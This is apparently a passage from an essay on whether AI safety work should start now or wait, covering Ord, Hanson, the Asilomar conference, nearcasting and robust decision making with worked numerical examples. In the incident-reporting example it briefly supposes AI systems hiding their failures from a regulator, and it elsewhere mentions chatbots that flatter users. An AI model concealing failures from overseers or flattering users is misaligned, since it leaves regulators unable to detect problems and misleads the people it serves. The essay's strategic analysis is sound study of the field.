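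Ord wanted people to start with work that nearsightedness affects less, rather than do nothing until the 2040s. This work includes checking whether the effort is heading in the right direction ("course setting"), building lasting skills and better organisations ("self-improvement"), and bringing in more people and money ("growth"). An hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as it otherwise would be. He also accepted some early research on specific risks if it would show whether a risk was credible, attract academics, or give a new movement something concrete to support.

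Robin Hanson makes a broader case for delay in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to develop as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and problems people mostly solve as they appear. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would quickly notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers or officers, a danger people already know how to guard against. Where an AI might hurt bystanders, as a driverless car could, he would rely on liability insurance.

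Hanson therefore sees little point in planning how to control AI long before anyone has seen how it does the jobs where losing control would matter. He says that people have usually needed such details to control past systems, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He would change his mind if he expected progress to be "lumpy", meaning that a few breakthroughs could suddenly put one system far ahead of all others. He doesn't mind small groups studying that possibility, as long as their budgets are in proportion to its probability. He is puzzled that many people who expect gradual progress still consider early work on AI risk so important.

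Hanson seems right to emphasize detail, but that emphasis leads to a different conclusion now than it did in 2022. AI agents already write and run programs for companies, so researchers can study how they fail at particular jobs. Those failures may not resemble failures in 2050, but they are the kind of concrete evidence he wanted people to wait for.

### Whether the knowledge will come in time

The most obvious danger of waiting is that transformative AI arrives first. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its late median, implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038. Someone who waits until the 2040s to start safety work will have done nothing useful if transformative AI comes sooner.

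Early arrival also makes work done now more valuable in two ways. Today's companies, products and laws are more likely to still be in place, so work designed for them is more likely to fit. Fewer people will also have worked on the problem. A reader who commented on Ord's essay in 2014 pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, a researcher who starts immediately does a larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10.

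These replies do not help if the wait really is twenty to thirty years. But even then, people may learn what to do only when it has become too hard to do. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

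Collingridge's example was the car, as the philosopher Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have anticipated problems such as air pollution and lead in petrol. Later generations understood these problems well but had come to depend on cars.

Collingridge agreed with Ord and Hanson that people can't foresee enough, but he advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct rather than wait. They could then discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. But, as Croy points out, being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy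 thinks that most technologies allow at least some reliable predictions, and that people who know very little should pursue a variety of options, including some that are easy to correct.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of experience, finds that rich democracies have controlled many dangers of new technology quite well, which is better than the dilemma suggests. Sometimes the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as with smoke from a new kind of factory. Regulators usually acted late, for example after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but they caught up. In other cases, such as aviation and nuclear power, nobody could calculate the risks precisely, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection.

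The success with pollution supports Hanson's view that people can deal with problems as they appear, but according to the article, catching up works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. Control has also been hardest, the article finds, for technologies that have many uses and whose dangers depend on how people respond to them. Smartphones are one of its examples, and general-purpose AI fits the description even better. Only a few companies can now build the most powerful AI systems, which makes these systems easier to regulate, much as nuclear power was, but that may change within twenty-five years.

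People can also fail to prepare for a problem they foresee, even when they have time. Nuclear engineers saw the waste problem coming, yet the article lists waste disposal in the United States and some other countries among the most serious unresolved risks of nuclear power.

### What early rules achieved at Asilomar

People who favour early rules often cite the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg gave up his plan to put the result into living bacteria after another scientist raised concerns. In 1973 a new method made such experiments much easier, and in July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to pause some of them.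 According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar to decide whether the research could safely resume.

The scientists at the Asilomar conference decided that most research on recombinant DNA could go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the conditions. It matched four levels of precaution to four levels of estimated risk, from a ban on eating in the laboratory to air locks and compulsory showers. For added safety, scientists would use bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those using genes for toxins, would have to wait. The organisers admitted that nobody could foresee every future experiment,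 so they wanted strict rules at first, which scientists would revise as they learned more. Collingridge proposed a similar remedy five years later.

The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding, and even companies that did not have to follow them generally did. But the scientists had overestimated the main danger. Twenty years and "literally millions of experiments" later, Berg (1995) wrote that the overwhelming opinion was that those who had seen no risk were right. The guidelines became looser over time, as those who wrote them had expected. The caution also had drawbacks. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale had warned that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

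The rules might not have been enough if the danger had been real. Katja Grace, who studied the conference as a possible precedent for AI safety, reports in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. She also gives an example of how much a precaution's benefit depends on the danger. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

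The conference also left out two important uses of the technology, weapons and business. Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, describes both in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). The Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become known at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

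The organisers knew that somebody might turn the technique into a weapon. They had deliberately excluded military and social questions from the programme, although one working group still warned about military uses and called for an international ban. David Baltimore, another organiser, later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country would respect the existing treaty against biological weapons (Jacobsen 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*). They were wrong, but the mistake may have mattered less than it seems, since Baltimore also told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones.

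Asilomar shows that people can write useful rules before they understand a technology well, provided they can revise them. It is much weaker evidence for work done twenty to thirty years ahead. Grace looked for signs that the scientists had prepared for dangers at least fifteen years away and found almost none. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time even on dangers more than five years off. The scientists were making rules for experiments they already knew how to do and badly wanted to get on with. Their most lasting contribution was probably the general improvement in laboratory safety, which would have been worthwhile even if recombinant DNA had posed no special danger.

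### What people can save for later

Money is the easiest thing to save. Ord estimates that at a real return of a few percent a year, money invested now could buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades. At 3%, the investment would slightly more than double in 25 years. This is a serious argument for waiting, but it holds only if researchers' pay grows more slowly than the investment.

Time is harder to save, because some research has to happen in order. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish each storey before starting the next. Suppose a safety method needs five rounds of research, each of which takes four years and builds on the results of the last. The work then takes twenty years however much money is available, so researchers who need it by 2050 have to start by 2030. Ord considered this the least certain of his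 reasons for starting early, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years. Serial depth seems most important for research that depends on evidence that takes years to gather, such as how an institution behaves over several changes of government.

Another early reader of Ord's essay noted that a movement may also break up, or its members may lose interest, before the time comes to act. The same reader argued that talking about research attracts people who like to talk, so a movement needs concrete research to attract people who want to do it. People also learn things from doing research that they couldn't learn from planning. If so, the growth Ord wanted depends on some of the specific research he wanted to postpone. He partly accepted this, and the disagreement is mostly about how much research a growing field needs.

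In January 2026 Toby Tremlett invited new comments on the essay and asked whether people had divided their efforts correctly since 2014. One reader replied that they should have put more into building the community and less into research, because the field still lacked enough talented and powerful people. The 2017 work on learning from human preferences, which later helped to produce ChatGPT, is a counterexample. It was specific research done in the decade when Ord wanted more effort to go into growth, and it seems to have been worth more than a tenth of the same work done later, though one success doesn't show that the average project did as well.

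Finally, safety work can help people long before transformative AI arrives. A safety case for driverless taxis protects passengers this year, and research on chatbots that flatter their users can help people who use them now. Delaying the work until the 2040s would lose those benefits. They may justify some projects that would not be worth doing for their long-term benefits alone.

### Putting numbers on now or later

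A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact, but its inputs are invented, so only the comparisons matter. Suppose a project would be worth 1 if it fitted the eventual deployment perfectly and none of it had gone out of date. If someone does the project now, its expected value is p × t, where p is the chance that the deployment context it assumes will arise and t is the share of its value that would survive changes in methods even in that context. This share would be low if Jon Gauthier is right about how quickly research goes out of date. If someone does the project later, its expected value is q × a, where q is the chance that there is still time to act and a is the chance of aiming the project correctly by then.

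| Choice | Inputs | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific work now | p = 0.2, t = 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Context-general work now | p = 0.8, t = 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Wait | q = 0.5, a = 0.7 | 0.35 |

On these figures, waiting is much better than context-specific work but worse than context-general work. The result for context-specific work is fairly robust. Even if all its value transferred, it would be worth only 0.20. With t at 0.5, it would beat waiting only if its assumed context had more than a 70% chance of arising, which is a lot to expect of any detailed description of 2050.

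Context-general work has a smaller lead over waiting. It loses that lead if less than about 44% of its value transfers, or if the chance that one of its contexts arises is below about 58%. Someone who thinks a new technical paradigm will make most present research obsolete should therefore doubt general work too. Hanson's point about investment can also reverse the result. If savings double before anyone spends them, waiting is worth 0.70. That value returns to 0.35 if the field has become so crowded by then that each unit of work adds only half as much.

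The inputs p and q are not independent, because both depend on whether AI arrives early. Suppose that time runs out only if AI arrives early, so a q of 0.5 means a 50% chance of early arrival. Suppose also that the context the specific project relies on has a 35% chance of being in place if AI arrives early and a 5% chance if it arrives late. With even odds of early and late arrival, these average to the 20% in the table. If the chance of early arrival rises to 80%, q falls to 0.2 and the value of waiting falls to 0.14. But p rises to 0.29, so context-specific work is worth 0.145, slightly more than waiting. If p had stayed at 0.2, context-specific work would still have been worth less than waiting.

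If the wait is certain to be long, the same assumptions favour delay much more strongly. Context-specific work is then worth 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, while waiting is worth 0.70. The ratio is less than a twentieth, so Ord's "less than a tenth" is not unreasonable for narrow projects. Waiting would also beat context-general work, which is worth 0.48. Someone who is sure that transformative AI is twenty to thirty years away can't use the chance of early arrival to justify working now, and needs another reason.

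Collingridge's dilemma may be a reason not to wait, because even if AI arrives late, people may no longer be able to change how it works or who controls it. If aiming correctly still has a 70% chance, context-general work now beats waiting whenever the chance of being able to act later is below about 69%. For anyone who expects a long wait, the choice depends largely on whether that chance is nearer 50% or 90%, and the history of technology doesn't clearly show which.

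People can also start at some point between now and the last moment. Suppose that after 5 years there is a 90% chance that they can still act and a 30% chance that they know where to aim, and that these chances are 50% and 70% after 15 years, and 10% and 95% after 25. If the value of waiting is the product of the two chances, it is 0.27 after 5 years, 0.35 after 15 and about 0.10 after 25. In this example, waiting for the best information is the worst of the three options, because by then people probably can't act on it.

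The calculation leaves out the benefits that safety work brings before transformative AI arrives. With the original figures, the context-specific project would be better than waiting only if those benefits were worth more than 0.25, a quarter of the project's value in the ideal case. A good safety case for driverless taxis might well be worth that much, but a detailed set of rules for an AI-run ministry in 2050 would not be, because no such ministry exists yet.

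### Doubting a project and doubting the field

A field can be likely to help even if each project in it is unlikely to. If twenty projects each have an independent 10% chance of helping, the probability that at least one helps is about 88%. But if all twenty depend on the same deployment context, and that context has a 20% chance of arising, the probability can't exceed 20%. Not knowing how AI will be deployed is therefore a much bigger problem when every project makes the same assumptions about it.

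A more basic doubt is whether people at the start of a technological revolution can steer it at all. Ben Garfinkel raised this in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to people interested in effective altruism. He agreed that AI would probably change the world enormously, but thought it was a good thing to work on only if people also had leverage, meaning they could find something that could go either way and whose effects would foreseeably last. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for the world of today. It is hard to think of anything the man could have done. Garfinkel also found few examples of decisions that had lasted for centuries, and fewer still where people could have known in advance which choice would be good.

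The example is persuasive about very distant effects, but less so about a wait of twenty to thirty years. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted to help the factory workers of 1805 had more information to use. In 1784, after a fever broke out at a cotton mill near Manchester, local doctors reported on conditions there and magistrates tried to keep child apprentices out of mills that worked them at night. Parliament passed a law on apprentices' hours in 1802, though it was poorly enforced. These people responded to a harm they could already see, without foreseeing railways or trade unions. Nobody can say how much their response affects the present.

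A catastrophe would also be a clear exception to Garfinkel's argument, because its effects would last even if no one could predict the rest of history. He considered this possibility but, like Hanson, found the published arguments for it thin and too dependent on simplified stories in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all others.

Even so, Garfinkel said he was "fairly optimistic" about AI safety and governance as fields to work in. He knew of no other area that offered much assurance of improving the distant future either, and thought fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind. The field has grown a great deal since 2018, so an extra researcher probably adds less now. But his reasoning still applies, because a field's priority depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and ignorance of the world in 2050 also reduces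 the value of many other efforts to improve it. That ignorance gives less reason to doubt work that helps people now, such as vaccinating children, so AI safety and governance should have somewhat lower priority relative to that work.

How much the field should cut early safety work depends partly on which other projects it could fund. If it divides its money equally between the specific and general projects in the table, the average value is 0.29. Waiting is worth 0.35, so a funder who looked only at the average would stop funding the work. Moving all the money into general projects would raise the average to 0.48 with no cut in spending. This assumes that there are enough good general projects to fund and that researchers can tell in advance which projects are general.

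## How to choose safety work when the deployment context is unknown

A funder who accepts that narrow projects are a poor bet over twenty-five years can choose what to fund instead by asking how each project would fare in several different futures, because nobody can work out how people will use AI in 2050 and pick the best project for that one future.

### Ord's advice for a long wait

In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes how different the world might be if transformative AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2028. A burst investment bubble may have destroyed some of today's leading AI companies. American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips. Unemployment above 10% could have turned voters against AI. Ord offers these as possibilities, not forecasts. He argues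 that such changes accumulate, partly through trends people can already see and partly by chance. He says little about dates as late as 2050, but his reasoning should apply even more strongly to them.

Ord also expects that the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely governments are to run the leading projects. In 80,000 Hours' interview transcript *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he tells Wiblin that it seems crazy to let a company create something more powerful than humanity, and that he expects voters and security officials to realise this over time. He agrees with Wiblin's suggestion that companies have been free to try because nobody believed they would succeed. If governments take over, a safety strategy aimed entirely at companies could become irrelevant.

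Ord thinks people who take a late arrival seriously should be less keen on projects that rely on details of today's world, and more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. They have less reason to compromise their values to please the people who now run companies and governments, since those people may be gone by then. People who warn about AI should avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for many years. They should also spend less time following news about which company is ahead.

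A treaty against superintelligence, for example, may become possible later. Governments might want one after a decade of alarming incidents, but only if somebody has already done the diplomatic and technical groundwork. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a project to find a fundamentally different way of making AI safe, with stronger guarantees. The project may look pointless if transformative AI arrives next year, but Ord thinks governments considering a delay in the 2030s will be readier to agree to one if a safer method is within reach.

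Projects that grow slowly gain most from a long wait. Ord's examples include new research fields, organisations, movements, books, foundational research and the training of students. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. Ten years ago he had to ask a colleague what "AI governance" meant, and now hundreds of people work on it. Both examples are successes described by someone involved, and most new movements presumably don't grow like this.

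Ord also estimates how much value such projects lose because they might finish too late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book loses about 20% of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker project, the loss hardly matters. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

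The 20% covers only the risk of being late. A project can also finish on time and be useless because the world has changed, which is the bigger danger over twenty to thirty years. If a project has an 80% chance of finishing in time but only a 30% chance of still being useful by then, it keeps about a quarter of its value. The risk that the world changes affects some slow projects much more than others. People in a research field or a movement can turn to a new problem, but a book about the AI companies of 2026 keeps the same subject even if those companies no longer matter in 2050.

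Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts don't know when AI will arrive will take this as permission to carry on as before. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and start earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them, rather than simply pick the more convenient date. Waiting for the experts to agree would be no better, because Ord thinks they probably won't agree about AI until it is upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

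A safety team can easily make the same mistake about deployment. It might reason that a few companies could still be selling chatbots in 2050, and then work as if that were certain.

Ord also warns about regret. If he were three and a half years into writing a book when transformative AI arrived, he would feel terrible about the wasted effort. He thinks people avoid long projects partly because they imagine this feeling, even when the project is the better choice on average. As Wiblin summarises it, feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

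### Planning for a world like today's

In 2022, Karnofsky took almost the opposite approach, which he called "nearcasting". Nearcasting means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to the present one, usually soon and through methods like today's. Karnofsky imagined a company about a year away from building such AI. The company trains its AI largely by having people approve or disapprove of what it does on many different tasks. The company can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a rival releasing something similar first. Karnofsky asked what the company should do with that time.

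Karnofsky didn't expect events to happen this way, and in particular he doubted that the world would go so suddenly from something like the present to something unrecognisable. But he thought people could reason about such a scenario in far more detail than about AI thirty years away. If AI does come soon, people will have little time to think then, so thinking done beforehand will be especially valuable. People can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how the advice changes. This is useful even for someone who expects a long wait, because advice that stays the same across several nearcasts made in quite different years probably depends less on the deployment context than advice that has to change each time.

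The case for working on present systems has strengthened since then. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that people with almost any skills can probably find useful work on making AI go well. Such work used to consist mostly of theorising about alignment or persuading others to care about it.

Nearcasting leaves out whatever becomes possible only after the world has changed, such as a treaty that no government would sign today. It also undervalues projects that need ten years to grow. The weakness of Ord's approach is that he tells people to expect a different world without saying which one. He has suggested that somebody list the things we would wish people had started now if we turned out to have ten or fifteen years, and says that very little thought has gone into this.

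Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still concentrate on an early arrival of advanced AI. He estimated about a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years. He also thought an early arrival would be riskier, and easier to prepare for because less will have changed. He added that work aimed at an early arrival tends to transfer fairly well to a later one, and better than the reverse.

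When Wiblin read this out, Ord agreed with nearly all of it and admitted he may have focused too much on the risk of finishing late. But he said Greenblatt's reasons don't apply to everyone. A civil servant with a good chance of a senior post by 2035 shouldn't give it up for a one-year project. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's claim about transfer, which matters a great deal if the wait is long. Research on learning from human preferences did carry over from 2017 to today's chatbots, but that was over less than ten years and within the same technical paradigm. The claim is plausible for a delay of five years and much less certain for one of twenty-five.

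### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) offer a more systematic way to plan for many futures at once, called "robust decision making". They developed it at RAND, an American research institute, for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. A team using the method looks for a plan that does reasonably well across a very wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future that seems most likely.

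The team first lists the actions it could take, the important things it can't control, the ways these might interact, and the standards by which different people would judge the results. A computer uses this information to generate anything from hundreds to millions of futures. Someone then proposes a plan, and the computer searches for futures in which it does much worse than the alternatives. The usual measure is regret:

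regret of a plan in a future = result of the best available plan in that future − result of this plan in that future

The team revises the plan to deal with the failures and searches for more. Good plans often include instructions for changing course, so the team also chooses signs that would show when to do so. After several rounds, it describes the futures in which the plan would still fail, so that whoever adopts the plan knows the risks they are accepting.

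Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. No plan that fixed its level of effort in advance did well across the whole range of futures. They had more success with plans that set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to meet them. The best plan they found also included a "safety valve" that keeps the cost of cutting emissions from rising too high (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, *Shaping the Future*, 2005). This plan did well in a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. They then asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the plan against those.

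Planners can apply a simple version of the method to AI without using a computer. Suppose a plan requires companies to report serious AI failures to a civilian regulator. It fails if armies run the most powerful systems, because secrecy laws would stop them from reporting. It also fails if hundreds of small services pass work to one another, because no single operator would see the whole failure. The planners could add a secret reporting channel with security-cleared staff and let anyone affected by a failure file a report. They would then watch for a government taking over a leading AI company, or for more incidents involving several operators, and prepare new rules for each case in advance. The revised plan would still not help if the first serious failure were a catastrophe, or if AI systems could hide their failures from the regulator, so a funder would need other projects for those dangers.

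Lempert and colleagues also draw on their colleague James Dewar's planning method, which separates actions meant to influence the future from actions that limit the damage if it turns out badly. In the reporting example, the secret channel limits the damage from military control. Persuading governments to let civilian inspectors into military AI projects would be an attempt to influence how that control works. Some safety work may change how AI is deployed, although most forecasts treat deployment as outside safety researchers' influence.

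The full method will be harder to apply to AI than to the environment. Economists and environmental scientists have equations that link growth, population and pollution, even if they disagree about the numbers, but nobody has comparable equations for who will own AI in 2050. A computer could generate a million futures from invented relationships and still miss the important ones. Lempert and colleagues say that leaving out an important future is a worse error than including an impossible one, which the team can remove later. This is good advice for AI too, but somebody has to think of the important future before the team can include it.

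### Three futures and three ways to choose

A small example shows how much can depend on the rule a funder uses. Suppose the funder can pay for one of three projects and considers three futures. In future A, a few firms sell general models, much as they do now. In B, states run the most powerful systems. In C, people mostly use many specialised services. The scores are invented and stand for how much good each project would do.

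| Project | A | B | C | Average if equally likely | Average if A has a 70% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tailored to A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 7.30 | 5 |
| Context-general research | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 5.55 | 4 |
| Training researchers | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.33 | 4.60 | 6 |

If the three futures are equally likely, training researchers has the highest average score. If A has a 70% chance and B and C have 15% each, tailored work has the highest average by a wide margin. A third rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities. A project's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below the best available score, and the funder picks the project whose largest regret is smallest. The best available score is 10 in A and 6 in both B and C. Training researchers has a regret of 6 in A and none in B or C, while tailored work has a regret of 5 in B and C. General research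 has a regret of at most 4 in any future, so the funder would pick it under this rule.

The rules disagree because they weight the same shortfalls differently. Equal probabilities put two thirds of the weight on B and C, where training does best. A 70% chance of A makes the tailored project's score of 10 there outweigh its failure in B and C. Minimax regret depends only on each project's worst shortfall, however unlikely, so it favors general research, which is close to the best project in all three futures, though it is not the best in any.

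Lempert and colleagues recommend checking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If B and C are equally likely, training has the best average when A has less than about a 43% chance, and tailored work has the best average when A has more than about 47%. General research leads only in the narrow range between them. The funder therefore only needs to judge whether A's chance is clearly above or below 45%. If A is today's arrangement continuing, and an upheaval would end it for good, a 4% chance of upheaval each year gives A a 36% chance of lasting 25 years, which favours training. Tailored work would be favoured only if the yearly chance were below about 3%.

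The result of treating the futures as equally likely depends on how the funder divides them up, so it is not a neutral choice even for someone who knows nothing. Suppose the funder splits A into one future in which American firms lead and another in which Chinese firms lead, with the same scores in both. If each of the four futures now has a 25% chance, A's total rises to 50%. Tailored work then becomes the best project, averaging 5.5 against 5.25 for general research and 5 for training, even though the funder has learned nothing about the world.

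Minimax regret avoids that problem but has another. Suppose someone offers a fourth project, tailored to C, which scores 1 in A, 1 in B and 11 in C. The best available score in C is now 11, so the largest regret of general research rises to 7, while training's stays at 6. Under minimax regret, the funder should therefore switch from general research to training, even though none of the three rules would select the new project.

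The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret as a practical rule for groups who are vague about probabilities and who agree that even the largest loss would be acceptable under at least some of their options. The second condition seriously restricts the rule's use in AI safety, because nobody would call the loss acceptable if the worst case were a catastrophe that the right project could have prevented. Lempert and colleagues note that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate a group's choice by lying about how likely they think each future is. They use a looser standard, looking for small regret across many futures and ways of valuing the results.

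This is all consistent with Ord's warning. Suppose a book would do 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, while a quick project would do 1 unit either way. With a one-in-five chance of early arrival, the book is worth 8 units on average and the quick project 1. The largest possible regret is 1 unit from choosing the book and 9 from choosing the quick project, so the book is also the better choice under minimax regret. The people Ord criticises imagine how they would feel if their work came too late, but not how much they would lose by never trying it.

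A funder who can divide the money has a better option than any of the three projects alone. If half the money does half the good, an even split between tailored work and training scores 7 in A and 3.5 in both B and C. Its largest regret is 3, less than that of general research. Splitting the money also fits Ord's advice, as Wiblin reports it, that a whole field should cover every plausible date while each person specialises. A researcher well placed to fix today's models can do that, as long as others prepare for B and C.

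### Unknown probabilities and missing futures

A more basic objection is that the funder has no basis for any of these numbers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about the distant effects of an action. In the first, there is no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. For example, helping someone across the road may slightly change the traffic, and so change which children are born years later. In the second, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, people have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, but no good way to weigh them.

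Training AI safety researchers looks like a case of complex cluelessness. Some will make AI safer, but others will take jobs making it more powerful or will invent techniques that do both, as happened with learning from human preferences. These effects don't obviously cancel out, and nobody has a reliable estimate of their net effect.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose any probability for future A from 20% to 80% is reasonable, with B and C equally likely. As the probability of A rises across that range, the average score rises from 2.8 to 8.2 for tailored work and from 4.8 to 5.7 for general research, but falls from 5.6 to 4.4 for training. No project is best across the whole range, so the funder may have no reason to prefer any of the three. The funder can still use the table to reject some projects. For example, one that scored 3 in every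 future would be worse than general research whatever the probabilities.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about what altruists should do when they can't foresee the effects of their actions, raises a harder problem, which he calls unawareness. There are some possibilities nobody has thought of, and many others that people understand only vaguely. Even a range of probabilities doesn't help with a future that isn't on the list. Suppose the table omits a future D, in which most of the researchers the funder trains end up speeding the development of dangerous AI. Training scores −10 there, general research 1 and tailored work 0. If A, B and C remain equally likely, a chance of only about 3% for D is enough to put training behind general research. The table could just as well omit a future E that would make training look far better than it does now.

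If the funder added a column for "something else", nobody could fill in its scores. Inventing surprises, as Lempert and colleagues did, helps with possibilities that people can think of when asked. A panel in 1970 might well have added games to its list of home services if pressed to look for omissions, but it is much less likely that any amount of pressing would have produced social media.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown possibilities cancel out just because they seem as likely to favour one project as another. The considerations people have thought of are not a fair sample of all that exist, and having no idea which project the rest favour is different from having evidence that they balance. This seems logically right, but it would apply equally to a decision to wait, or to give the money to a hospital, because those choices also have distant effects that nobody can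 foresee. So unawareness isn't a reason to postpone safety work. If the argument succeeds, distant effects give no reason to choose any of these options over the others.

The problem is smaller for a funder with a narrower aim. Greaves and DiGiovanni ask whether an action is good overall, counting all its effects on everyone for all time. Someone who wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years has far fewer effects to consider, and can learn something from experience. Aviation's reporting programmes, for example, stayed useful through decades of changes that their founders could not have listed in advance. This gives some reason to think that people can build safety institutions that survive surprises, although it doesn't show that the programmes made the world better in the very long run. The evidence is also weaker because institutions that failed are easier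 to forget.

Someone who is convinced by DiGiovanni's argument can still choose between projects by their effects on people now. This could reverse the usual advice. If nobody can say anything useful about effects in 2050, a safety case that protects passengers in driverless taxis this year may be better than general research whose benefits are all in the distant future.
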